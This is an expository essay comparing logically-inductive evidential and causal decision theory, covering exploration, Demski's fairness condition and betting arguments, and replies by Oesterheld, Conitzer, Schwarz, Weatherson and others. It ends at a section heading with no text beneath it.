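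| Problem | CDT | EDT without self-knowledge | LIEDT and LICDT, predictor knows only what they know | LIEDT and LICDT, predictor foresees every act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

The two agents thus agree in every case. They follow CDT's usual prescription when facing one kind of predictor and EDT's when facing the other.

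Demski later noticed that, depending on how they explore, both agents can end up refusing even a perfect blackmailer, for what he called "an absolutely terrible reason". Suppose that an agent explores by doing something else whenever it is more than 99% sure of its act, and that the disaster happens on only one day in 100,000. If the agent would pay on even 1% of days, about 99.9% of its letters would arrive on days when it pays. The inductor would learn this and become more than 99% sure that a letter means payment, and the exploration rule would then make the agent refuse. The agent therefore pays on fewer than 1% of days, but only because paying more often would make it too sure that it will pay.

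The same rule loses the agent money in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes and the predictor fills the large one only if she foresees that the agent will then take it alone. If the agent kept seeing the large box full, it would become too certain that it would take only that box, and the rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this, so after a limited number of rounds with the large box full, the agent always finds it empty.

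### The Law of Logical Causality

The pattern fits Demski's Law of Logical Causality, under which an agent must treat something as an effect of its own act if that thing would change the probability it assigns to the act.

The Law does not apply to a Newcomb predictor who knows only the agent's probabilities, because learning her prediction would not change them. The agent may then treat the prediction as a settled fact. In XOR Blackmail with a perfect researcher, the Law does apply to the disaster. After a letter arrives, an agent that usually pays is nearly sure that it will pay, but learning of a disaster would make it certain that it won't. The agent must therefore treat the disaster as an effect of refusing.

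The Law does not require the agent to know which act it will take. Demski gives the example of playing rock-paper-scissors against a friend who is exactly as clever as you are. If you noticed yourself leaning towards rock, you would expect your friend to notice too, and would lean away again. You end up balanced between the three throws, aware of this, and assigning each throw the right probability. Learning your friend's guess would not change those probabilities, so the guess need not be downstream of your throw.

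LICDT obeys the Law because it learns about causes by experiment. In a randomised trial, a coin toss determines who gets the treatment, so nothing else can influence both the treatment and the outcome, and any correlation between them must come from the treatment affecting the outcome. LICDT makes the same inference when it explores. Anything that predicted the exploration will be correlated with the act during exploration, so the agent will classify it as an effect of the act, whether or not it is one.

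### When the two agents agree

LIEDT and LICDT differ only in that LIEDT also counts days when the agent acts deliberately, while LICDT counts only days when it explores. Suppose LIEDT has settled on one act and takes the others only when exploring. Its expectations for the others then match LICDT's, because they come from the same days. The two agents can still disagree about the act LIEDT has settled on, if that act leads to different results when chosen deliberately than when taken in exploration.

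Demski excludes this possibility with a condition he calls fairness. A decision problem is fair if it meets two requirements. Any two agents whose probabilities for each act approach the same limits must also face the same expected utility for each act in the limit, and that utility must be the same whether the act is exploratory or deliberate. Without such a condition, an environment could penalize agents that use one decision theory for their reasons rather than their acts. The condition also excludes Troll Bridge, where part of the environment is correlated with the mechanism that makes the agent explore. Demski did not think his definition was especially good, and invited alternatives.

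If a problem is fair and the expected utilities vary continuously with the agent's probabilities, there is at least one equilibrium, a mixed strategy that remains a best response to the expectations it produces. LIEDT and LICDT have the same equilibria, and if either agent converges, it converges to one of them. The two agents may still behave differently, because they may converge to different equilibria or fail to converge.

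Demski proved a much narrower result about their behaviour. LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same distribution over acts if the utility depends only on the act, in the same way every day and for every agent, and no two acts are equally good. Exploration ensures that the inductor eventually learns the utilities well enough to rank the acts correctly, and both agents then take the best one except when exploring. Demski called the theorem "fairly boring", but it covers Newcomb's problem with a predictor who foresees every act, where taking one box always yields 9 and taking both yields 0.

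Demski made a stronger conjecture about problems he called deterministically fair, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's act and the probabilities its own inductor gives to its acts. One example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is the agent's equal. If such a problem is continuous, he expects that the mixed strategies LICDT can converge to with some logical inductor are the same ones LIEDT can converge to with some inductor. Even if this is true, the two agents might choose differently when given the same inductor.

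Bell and colleagues proved a related result for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward from each act and updates the estimate after every trial. If the program eventually takes only the acts it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. The program needs no theory of causation or explicit beliefs about itself. Once its policy is nearly constant, it can only observe what each act yields given that policy, which is the comparison that ratifiability requires. If the program stops exploring, it only has to meet the weaker condition that all the acts it keeps taking are equally good, so it could settle on one-boxing.

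Bell and colleagues also found that learners may never converge to a policy. Suppose that Death knows the agent's policy but not which city the agent will randomly draw from it, and that travelling is free. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to each city half the time. A program that almost always takes the act it ranks highest can't converge to that policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, their simulated learners kept switching between throws, and stayed with each one for longer and longer. We can infer little about agents that behave like this from the agreement between LIEDT and LICDT in equilibrium.

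### What a random trial leaves out

Exploration was originally meant to solve a different problem. A logical inductor may never correct a false belief about an act that the agent avoids, as Scott Garrabrant's five-and-ten example shows. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) argues that exploration has a serious flaw, because the agent may not be equally predictable when it explores and when it acts deliberately.

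In his example, an agent outputs either 5 or 10 each day, and its utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ=5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a small reward for outputting 10 and a much larger one for being predicted to output 5. An agent that outputs 5 on 99% of days averages about 0.104, while one that outputs 10 on 99% of days averages about 0.011. Yet the agent converges to outputting 10. On a day when it explores, the inductor's probability that it will output 5, Pₙ(Aₙ=5), is the same whichever number it tries, so 10 always looks better by 0.005. The agent never outputs 5 consistently for long enough to raise that probability, so it never discovers the larger reward.

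The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and both do worse than at the start. The agent does not connect this loss with its choice, because on any single day its act is independent of the prediction.

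Bell and colleagues describe a more practical version with self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests a car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers won't know which kind of day it is, so they will treat the car the same way on both. The trial might well favour careful driving. But if the company then sells many cars that are always careful, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The trial correctly measured the effect of one careful day, but it didn't measure the effect of being known to be careful.

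Garrabrant's example meets Demski's fairness condition. The problem is even deterministically fair, because given the inductor's probabilities on a particular day, outputting 5 yields the same utility whether the agent does so deliberately or as exploration. LIEDT and LICDT agree here and both miss the large reward, so the example is consistent with the claim that the two agents coincide. But it is an objection to relying on their shared expectations when a policy has effects that no single act has.

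*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and predicts a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed what it gets on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who foresees the choice, the hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts a million is correct on every test, so the agent learns to take one box.

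LIEDT and LICDT also take one box against that predictor. The difference is clearer in the prisoner's dilemma, where Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can converge to cooperating almost all the time, although each cares only about its reward in the current round. Their criterion does not require an agent's tests to be independent of what its opponent does, and they find it implausible that rationality should require randomising. So LIEDT and LICDT tend to defect partly because of how they explore, not simply because they learn.

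### A kind of causation that exploration does not reveal

Garrabrant's example mostly didn't change Demski's view of counterfactuals, since he already thought such problems needed other tools. He found XOR Blackmail harder to accept, because paying the researcher doesn't seem to prevent the disaster, yet every experiment LICDT performs after receiving a letter suggests that it does. Demski wrote that he did not know where this notion of causation came from or whether to trust it.

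*XOR Blackmail & Causality* represents the problem as a causal network. One node is the disaster, and another, A′, is what the agent would do on seeing the letter. Neither has parents, and both have arrows to the letter. The agent's actual act copies A′ if the letter arrives, and otherwise the agent pays nothing. Utility depends on the act and the disaster. A CDT agent evaluates paying by deleting the arrows into the act, which leaves the probability of the disaster unchanged, so it refuses. An EDT agent infers A′ from the act, and the disaster from A′ and the letter, so it pays. Knowing its own policy doesn't help the EDT agent, because exploration varies A′ itself and the researcher sees the result. Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment that A′ could be an earlier physical state of the agent rather than an abstract fact about an algorithm, which makes the causal structure quite ordinary.

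The correlation that misleads the agents appears only on days with a letter. Whether a letter arrives depends on both the disaster and the agent's response, so the two are correlated on those days even though they are independent overall. Suppose an observer recorded every day whether a disaster happened and whether the agent would have paid if it had received a letter. The observer would find the same 1% disaster rate on days when the agent would have paid and days when it would have refused. So experience contains evidence that paying is useless, but LIEDT and LICDT cannot use it because they condition on the letter before comparing their acts. An updateless agent could use it because it chooses its policy before any letter arrives.

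Causal and evidential expectations can also differ while an agent is still learning which model of its situation to use. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) considers an agent playing chicken against a copy of itself. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. On one hypothesis, the agent can change its own move without changing the copy's. This makes driving straight look profitable, but whenever the agent acts on the hypothesis, the copy does too, and they crash. The hypothesis therefore consistently assigns driving straight a higher utility than the agent should expect given that it adopts the hypothesis and drives straight.

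The proposed remedy is to reject any hypothesis for which these two figures differ, with the difference weighted by the probability that the agent will adopt that hypothesis. If the agent has finitely many hypotheses, a true one among them passes this test and a related test of accuracy, and the agent learns the relevant utilities, then its average shortfall compared with an agent that used the true hypothesis from the start shrinks to zero. The weighting makes the test very lenient towards hypotheses the agent almost never adopts, because the agent's conditional expectations for them may rest on almost no evidence.

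## The betting argument that counterfactual and conditional expectations must match

When LIEDT and LICDT agree, it is because of how they learn. In 2020 Demski published an argument that does not depend on how an agent learns or constructs its counterfactuals. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectation for some act differs from its conditional expectation, and the agent gives that act a nonzero probability. A bookmaker can then offer the agent two trades that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss.

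The argument is meant to show, one act at a time, that cdt(a) equals edt(a). A difference between them can cost the agent money even when both theories recommend the same choice. With the predictor who is only 50.02% accurate, for instance, the two values for one-boxing can differ by $400, which a bookmaker can exploit as long as the agent might take one box. The argument also applies to CDT in the broad sense, because the bookmaker needs only the value of cdt(a), not the counterfactuals used to calculate it.

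### Christiano's argument for EDT

Demski describes his argument as a formal version of a simple case for EDT that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in *EDT vs CDT* (2018). Christiano imagines choosing between two options, L and R. If he picks L, he expects whatever outcomes are likely given that he picks L, and the same goes for R. He is therefore choosing between two conditional distributions, and should pick the one with the higher expected utility. He never expects to face the distribution CDT uses, in which something outside him sets his act, so he sees no reason to consider it.

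In one version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts 10 in the large box if she foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The small box always holds 1. The agent thinks it is as likely to take one box as two, so it also thinks the large box is as likely to be full as empty. EDT values one-boxing at 10, while CDT values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The second term in the CDT calculation is for taking one box and finding it empty, which the agent believes cannot happen.

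A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes, for the usual reason that the small box adds 1 whatever the large one holds. Christiano's argument illustrates the evidential view vividly but gives its opponents little reason to adopt it. Demski tries to give them a reason by constructing a case that causal decision theorists would also count as a loss.

### A bet bought and sold back

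A Dutch book argument starts from a theorem about when a set of bets guarantees one side a net loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, will pay $1.20 for a pair that always returns $1, so their two probabilities cannot both be reasonable. Demski guessed in 2018 that a similar argument would work against counterfactual expectations that differ from conditional ones, if the agent had to place one of its bets as part of the act.

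In the Newcomb example, the bookmaker makes his first offer just before the agent chooses. He sells a bet that pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box and nothing if it takes both, where U is what the agent gets from the boxes alone. If U − 5 is negative, the agent owes the bookmaker. The agent thinks there is an even chance that it will one-box, and it expects U to be 10 if it does, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to it. It buys the bet for 1.

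While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker makes his second offer, to buy the bet back for 0.5. The agent now has four options, which CDT values as follows, not counting the 1 it has already paid.

| Option | Boxes | Bet or sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, keep the bet | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One box, sell the bet | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Both boxes, keep the bet | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both boxes, sell the bet | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

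If the agent takes both boxes, the bet is void and so worth 0. If it takes one box, the bet is also worth 0, because under CDT the chance that the box is full stays at one half and the agent is as likely to lose 5 as to win 5. Selling the bet for 0.5 is therefore better whichever boxes the agent takes. But the agent paid 1 for the bet, so after selling it is 0.5 worse off than if it had refused to trade.

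The same recipe works for any act a with a probability above zero. If edt(a) is higher than cdt(a), the bet pays U − cdt(a) when the agent does a. If edt(a) is lower, it pays cdt(a) − U. Before the choice, the bet is worth

P(a) · |edt(a) − cdt(a)|,

and during the choice it is worth nothing. The bookmaker can sell at any price below the first figure and buy back at half that price. He needs to know only P(a), cdt(a) and edt(a), all of which the agent knows too, so he isn't profiting from inside information.

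Even an agent that follows CDT uses a conditional expectation for the first trade, because buying the bet is a separate act from choosing boxes and the agent is still uncertain about that later choice. In the second trade, the agent decides whether to sell the bet as part of the same act by which it takes the boxes. CDT therefore has to evaluate the sale as well, even if it is only a rule for choosing acts and not for valuing bets.

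The betting argument doesn't mention causes, so it also applies to theories with logical counterfactuals. An FDT agent in the smoking lesion problem values smoking at −10, while EDT values it at about −42 if the agent has not noticed whether it has the craving. If the agent gives itself the general population's 28% chance of smoking, a bet on the difference is worth about 9 to it beforehand and nothing while it chooses. Demski draws a similar consequence for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and calls it unfortunate. If Newcomb's predictor is good but knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose, EDT recommends two boxes, so a theory that values one-boxing more highly in this case can be Dutch-booked.

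The smoker could avoid this loss by adopting EDT's value for smoking, or by finding out whether it has the craving, after which both theories give the same values anyway. The bookmaker's profit shows that something in the agent's attitudes needs to change, but not that the agent should stay ignorant of the craving and change its counterfactuals.

### Whether the bet changes the choice

Demski assumes that the bookmaker's arrival doesn't change how likely the agent is to take one box. This is a substantial assumption, because a bet that pays out if the agent one-boxes might give it a reason to one-box.

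Alex Appel made this point against an early version of the argument. Suppose an agent prefers the left of two paths and would almost never take the right one unless a cosmic ray disrupted its decision. Taking the right path is then strong evidence of a cosmic ray, although it does not cause one. But a bet generous enough to make the right path attractive gives the agent an ordinary reason to take it. Taking it is then no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, which removes the difference between counterfactual and conditional expectations that the bookmaker meant to exploit.

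The Newcomb example has the same weakness if the bet is as large as the one above. Suppose the agent holds the bet and comes to expect that it will one-box, so it becomes certain that the large box is full. Taking one box and keeping the bet is then worth 10 + 5 = 15, while taking both boxes and selling the bet is worth 11 + 0.5 = 11.5. The bet has made one-boxing ratifiable, and the agent would make a large profit from the bookmaker.

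Demski responds by making the bets small. If the bookmaker divides all his figures by ten, one-boxing with the bet is worth at most 10.5 and two-boxing with the sale 11.05 when the box is certainly full. Selling is then part of the best option whatever the agent comes to believe about the box, and it loses 0.05 for certain. Small bets might still tip the balance between acts that are exactly tied. Demski concedes that the reply is not fully convincing, and that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence, though he does not know what those laws would be. Ordinary Dutch book arguments also assume that the usual laws apply to such things, for example when people bet on an election they can vote in.

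### Whether the agent has simply changed its mind

People often buy something and sensibly sell it at a loss after learning more. Perhaps the agent could justify its second trade the same way if it learned which act it was going to take.

Demski replies that the agent makes no observation between the two trades, and that considering an act is different from knowing that one will do it. He adds that even if the agent did learn something between the trades, that would not excuse the loss. An agent may reasonably sell after some discoveries and keep the bet after others, but if it can foresee that it will sell whatever it discovers, it should not buy.

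The calculation supports his view. If the agent actually learned its act before the second offer, it would value the bet at 5 if it learned that it would one-box and at 0 if it learned that it would two-box. These values average to 2.5, the value it began with, and it would sell only in the second case. CDT values the bet at 0 in both cases. Learning cannot explain this, because the two later values then average to 0 instead of 2.5.

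The argument as Demski states it has a more serious problem if the agent knows about the second offer in advance. The agent then also knows that it will accept that offer, so it can see that buying the bet will cost it 0.5 for nothing, and decline. Demski's earlier essay *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) had already dealt with this by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first.

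The same change repairs the newer construction. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 for a promise to pay him U − 5 if it one-boxes. Under CDT the promise is worth 0, so the agent will accept even if it never bought the bet. An agent that foresees this expects 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 on average without the bet. If it first buys the bet for 1, the bet and the promise cancel, and it loses 0.5 for certain. It would prefer to make neither trade, but it cannot stop itself from making the second, so it buys the bet as insurance.

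The 2019 essay used Death in Damascus, with the trades in the opposite order. When the agent decides where to go, it also decides to pay 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if it survives, since it thinks either city offers an even chance of survival. Once it has acted, it is sure it will die, so it sells for 0.5 a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two promises cancel, so it loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

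### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a more direct argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In their problem, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no random device whose outcome she can't predict.

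Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money with probability only 0.25, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. EDT therefore recommends that he buy nothing. CDT instead uses the probabilities he had before taking his choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. Before he pays, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so CDT recommends buying it for an expected profit of at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he and the seller agree that the box is probably empty.

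A causal decision theorist may object that the loss is an average and that the dispute is about which average to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers not to sell the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast and expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

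Putting the extra choice first avoids the problem of foresight. If the seller had instead offered to cancel the purchase afterwards for a small fee, a buyer who foresaw this offer might not have bought the box. When the extra choice comes first, the buyer pays because he foresees what he will do later. An agent that used EDT on Monday but knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

These cases have a narrower target than Demski's. They count only against theories that hold the prediction fixed, since FDT and similar theories recommend refusing the boxes, as EDT does. They also test what the agent chooses, and do not directly test whether its expectations match for acts on which the theories already agree. However, they do not require the buyer to be uncertain about his act in any particular way, because the two probabilities sum to at least 1 whatever he believes about himself.

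### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller can profit even from a buyer who is hard to predict, because she only needs to do slightly better than guessing. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the other one. That is enough to tempt him if he thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box, and she still profits on average. People are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against humans. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller had read, she could predict its choice with certainty.

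A buyer could gain 50 cents on average by choosing between the boxes with a fair coin toss that the seller cannot foresee. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better. Ratifiability does require the buyer to toss the coin, because that is the only stable choice. The seller can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees a coin. Buying at random is then worse than buying nothing, and the buyer is back in the original problem, where no option is ratifiable.

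A causal decision theorist could also appeal to risk aversion. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that in similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. A causal decision theorist could therefore choose the safe option, or reject the wish to play safe as irrational. This reply applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, because they stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, but it does not help against Demski's bookmaker. With a perfect predictor, the agent expects the bookmaker's bet to pay 5 or nothing, so even a cautious agent will pay something for it. While the agent is choosing, however, the same bet is, under CDT, a gamble with an average value of zero, so a cautious agent is even more eager to sell it.

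Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest that CDT might use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the worst of them. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. This keeps CDT's central recommendation but gives up the single probability distribution that cdt(a) depends on.

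Schwarz defends CDT by being more selective about equilibria. He is responding to Ahmed's Psycho Insurance case, in which an agent may press a button. Pressing costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor predicted it and gains $1 otherwise. Afterwards, the agent may take a bet that pays 50 cents if the predictor was right and costs $1.50 if she was wrong. An agent that does both loses 50 cents for certain. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends pressing and then betting whenever the agent thinks the predictor more likely than not predicted pressing.

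Schwarz replies that this belief should not survive deliberation. If the agent decides not to press, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, take the bet and expect to gain 50 cents. That state is stable and better than the stable states in which the agent presses (−$0.50) or remains evenly undecided ($0). An agent following a form of CDT that requires the best equilibrium therefore never presses. Schwarz adds that pressing may not be stable. Had the agent unexpectedly not pressed, it might have thought the predictor was wrong and refused the bet, ending with $0 instead of a loss.

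This is a good answer to Psycho Insurance, but it works only if there is a better equilibrium to choose. In Adversarial Offer without a coin, the only stable state is indecision between the two boxes, and the buyer leaves that state when he buys one. Death in Damascus also has only one equilibrium.

Schwarz accepts some foreseeable losses. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he describes a game for two players in which a coin decides whether a box contains money. Whatever the other player does, opening the box gains a player $60 if the coin lands one way and costs $40 if it lands the other way, in which case it also costs the other player $40. Each player can first buy a favourable bet on the coin for $65 that pays $140. Two causal decision theorists who reason alike both buy the bet, open the box and lose $5 each however the coin lands. If both bought the bet but left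 the box closed, they would gain $5 each on average. Schwarz is convinced that CDT is right to open it. This choice is easier to defend than buying a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because a player who declines every offer can still lose money if the other player opens the box.

### Is this only the inconsistency we already knew about?

CDT and EDT both sometimes recommend a plan and later recommend abandoning it. Before Newcomb's predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying for a commitment to take one box, but afterwards it recommends taking both. If both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends the commitment before the agent looks inside and taking both boxes afterwards. A causal decision theorist could regard the Dutch books as further cases of a weakness that both theories share.

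Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in the familiar cases something happens between the two decisions. CDT's advice changes because the agent can no longer influence the prediction, and EDT's changes because the agent has seen the money. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only change is that the buyer regards Tuesday's choice as an event to forecast on Monday and a decision to make on Tuesday.

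Ahmed gives another reason to take the loss seriously. As Schwarz reports in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the simplest case for two-boxing relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would make it better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. The buyer who pays 20 cents violates the principle for sequences, because he knows that refusing twice would have left him 20 cents richer. Someone who accepts the principle for single acts can still reject it for sequences, but needs a reason to treat the two differently.

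Demski adds that EDT is consistent over time in a large class of problems where payoffs depend only on the acts an agent takes, not on what it would have done elsewhere. He pictures all possible histories as a tree. A later act affects only the branch on which the agent takes it. From an earlier point, the act contributes its later utility multiplied by the probability of reaching that branch, so the agent ranks the later acts in the same order at both times. The class includes the ordinary Newcomb problem, where a CDT agent would like to commit itself in advance. It excludes XOR Blackmail and the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

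EDT is also vulnerable to some Dutch books. Conitzer published one against it in 2015, using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases her memory in between. Asked on waking how likely heads is, "halfers" say one half and "thirders" say one third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a book against CDT agents who are thirders. Hitchcock had already constructed one against CDT halfers, so CDT agents are vulnerable whichever answer they give. The only matching book against EDT that the paper cites is against thirders. The paper attributes CDT's vulnerability to letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect its decision. That diagnosis also fits the Newcomb example, where CDT's value of 5 includes the impossible case of one-boxing and getting nothing.

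Brian Weatherson warns against judging either theory by how much its followers win. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), he describes a game in which followers of EDT foreseeably earn less than followers of some versions of CDT. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. He has not seen the coin, but he has almost certainly predicted the player's strategy for both results. If the coin landed heads, Up pays 40 when the demon guesses heads and 400 when he guesses tails, while Down pays nothing. If it landed tails, Up pays 40 when he guesses heads and 28 when he guesses tails, while Down pays 0 and 44 respectively.

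Everyone should say Up after heads. After tails, the player's expected payoffs depend on what the demon predicted for that result. If the demon learns nothing from his prediction, or the player does something he didn't predict, the demon guesses at random.

| After tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Player says Up | 34 | 40 |
| Player says Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT compares the payoffs when the demon is right, 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and recommends Down. But a player who says Up after heads and Down after tails reveals how the coin landed and earns only 40 or 44, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the rows, 74 for Up and 66 for Down, and recommends Up. The player then says Up however the coin lands, so the demon has to guess, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

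Weatherson uses this game to argue that an evidentialist cannot coherently defend EDT by citing its higher average winnings in Newcomb's problem. He does not present it as an objection to EDT, which would earn more if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though that prize is irrelevant to the choice after tails, the only choice on which the two theories differ. His argument is convincing, but it does not answer the betting argument against CDT. The EDT player earns less than a CDT player would, but does not accept trades that guarantee a loss it could have avoided by declining them. The demon also responds to what the player would have done had the coin landed the other way, so the game falls outside the class for which Demski claims that EDT is consistent.

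An earlier case by Wells comes closer to a Dutch book against EDT. An EDT agent pays at the first step to prevent itself from making a second-step choice that is bad from the first step's standpoint on every plausible theory. Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair, because EDT and CDT agents have different evidence at the first step about what they will do at the second. Weatherson answers that the two agents also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where Ahmed is willing to compare their winnings. Ahmed's objection would apply equally to the 20 cents that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays on Monday, but not to the single purchase on Tuesday.

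### Where the probability comes from

Demski's bookmaker can charge for his bet only if the agent might perform the act in question. Alex Mennen objected that this assumes a lot about an agent that follows a deterministic rule, and that the argument fails once we explain why the agent is uncertain.

Suppose first that the uncertainty comes from exploration. An agent in the Newcomb example intends to take both boxes and sell the bet, but takes each of the other three combinations 0.5% of the time. It therefore one-boxes 1% of the time, so cdt(one box) is 0.1 and edt(one box) is 10. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 0.04 that pays 9.9 if the agent one-boxes, then offers to buy it back for 0.02. Usually the agent sells and loses 0.02, but once in 200 times it one-boxes while still holding the bet and gains 9.86. It makes about 0.03 on average, so this is not a Dutch book. The bet is valuable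 because the agent might deviate from its plan, and since selling is part of that plan, the agent sometimes still holds the bet when it deviates.

Mennen adds that if the agent could also decide what to do with the bet after a slip, it would keep the bet. CDT's value for one-boxing is the value of choosing to one-box, which doesn't apply when the agent one-boxes by accident. Another commenter gives the example of insurance against a seizure that makes someone press a harmful button. A person who has resolved not to press the button has no reason to cancel the insurance, because the seizure may still come. A causal decision theorist who distinguishes the decision from the bodily movement can recommend keeping the insurance.

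The agent might instead be uncertain because it expects to receive information before it acts. By the time it acts, it will know its act, and its expectations may have changed. If the bet refers to the agent's earlier value for cdt(a), the agent might not want to sell. If it refers to the later value, the agent won't buy, because it knows the bet will be worth nothing once the agent is certain of doing a.

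Demski accepts that the argument applies only to acts that have some probability immediately before the decision. He replies that a deterministic agent may still be unable to work out what it will do, as a logical inductor often is. He adds that CDT is supposed to advise everyone, including agents that explore. An exploring agent may avoid the Dutch book by sometimes departing from CDT's advice, but CDT still advises it to buy the bet and then sell it for less. This second reply has some force against causal decision theorists who test EDT on agents that EDT would never produce, such as the undecided smoker. It is weaker against a version of CDT that evaluates decisions and allows for slips, since that version does not advise selling.

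Mennen's explanations do not fit Death in Damascus, where the agent is not exploring or waiting for news. Joyce's version of CDT leaves the agent almost evenly undecided between staying and going, and it values staying at 49.5 although it is certain to die if it stays. A bet that pays 49.5 − U if the agent stays is worth about 25 to the agent before it chooses and nothing while it is choosing. Selling the bet remains part of the agent's best option even if its probabilities shift while it chooses, because whenever staying looks bad enough to make the bet worth keeping, going looks better than staying and keeping it. Demski thinks his argument rules out the usual CDT treatment of this problem, and here he seems to be right.

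Newcomb's problem is different because an agent that knows it follows CDT is certain that it will take both boxes, so it will pay nothing for a bet on taking one. The argument then requires only that its counterfactual and conditional expectations match for taking both, which they already do. By 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski was nonetheless treating the match as a general constraint on counterfactuals. He reported that Sam Eisenstat, who had long favoured letting counterfactuals vary more freely, had come to accept the argument. In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), Christiano also considers acts that an agent has ruled out, and he counts the need to condition on the impossible as an important argument for CDT.

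## Acts the agent is certain it will not take

EDT does not define a value for an act that the agent is certain it will not take, because the ratio defining conditional probability is then 0/0. Demski's 2017 theorem avoids this by assuming exploration, and LIEDT and LICDT avoid it by exploring. In the betting argument, the bookmaker can't charge anything for a bet on an act with zero probability. Demski observes in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that each of his arguments for the CDT=EDT thesis seems to require acts with probabilities above zero.

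An agent that knows its utilities, beliefs and decision rule can often work out which act it will choose, and the acts it rejects then have probability zero. The thesis therefore needs an agent that knows its own tendencies well enough to screen off hidden causes but does not know which act it is about to take. The agent in the 2017 theorem qualifies because it knows its mixed strategy but not the result of the draw. An agent that simply takes the best act has no draw to be uncertain about. CDT can still value the acts such an agent rejects, but EDT cannot, because conditional expectations are undefined for acts with probability zero.

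One response is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the ratio. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions that philosophers have considered this, partly so that agents can condition on events of probability zero. The agent can then have a conditional expectation for an act it has ruled out, but its other probabilities do not determine that expectation. Someone certain to take both of Newcomb's boxes could value one-boxing at nothing or at a million dollars without contradicting their other beliefs.

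### Taking five when ten is on offer

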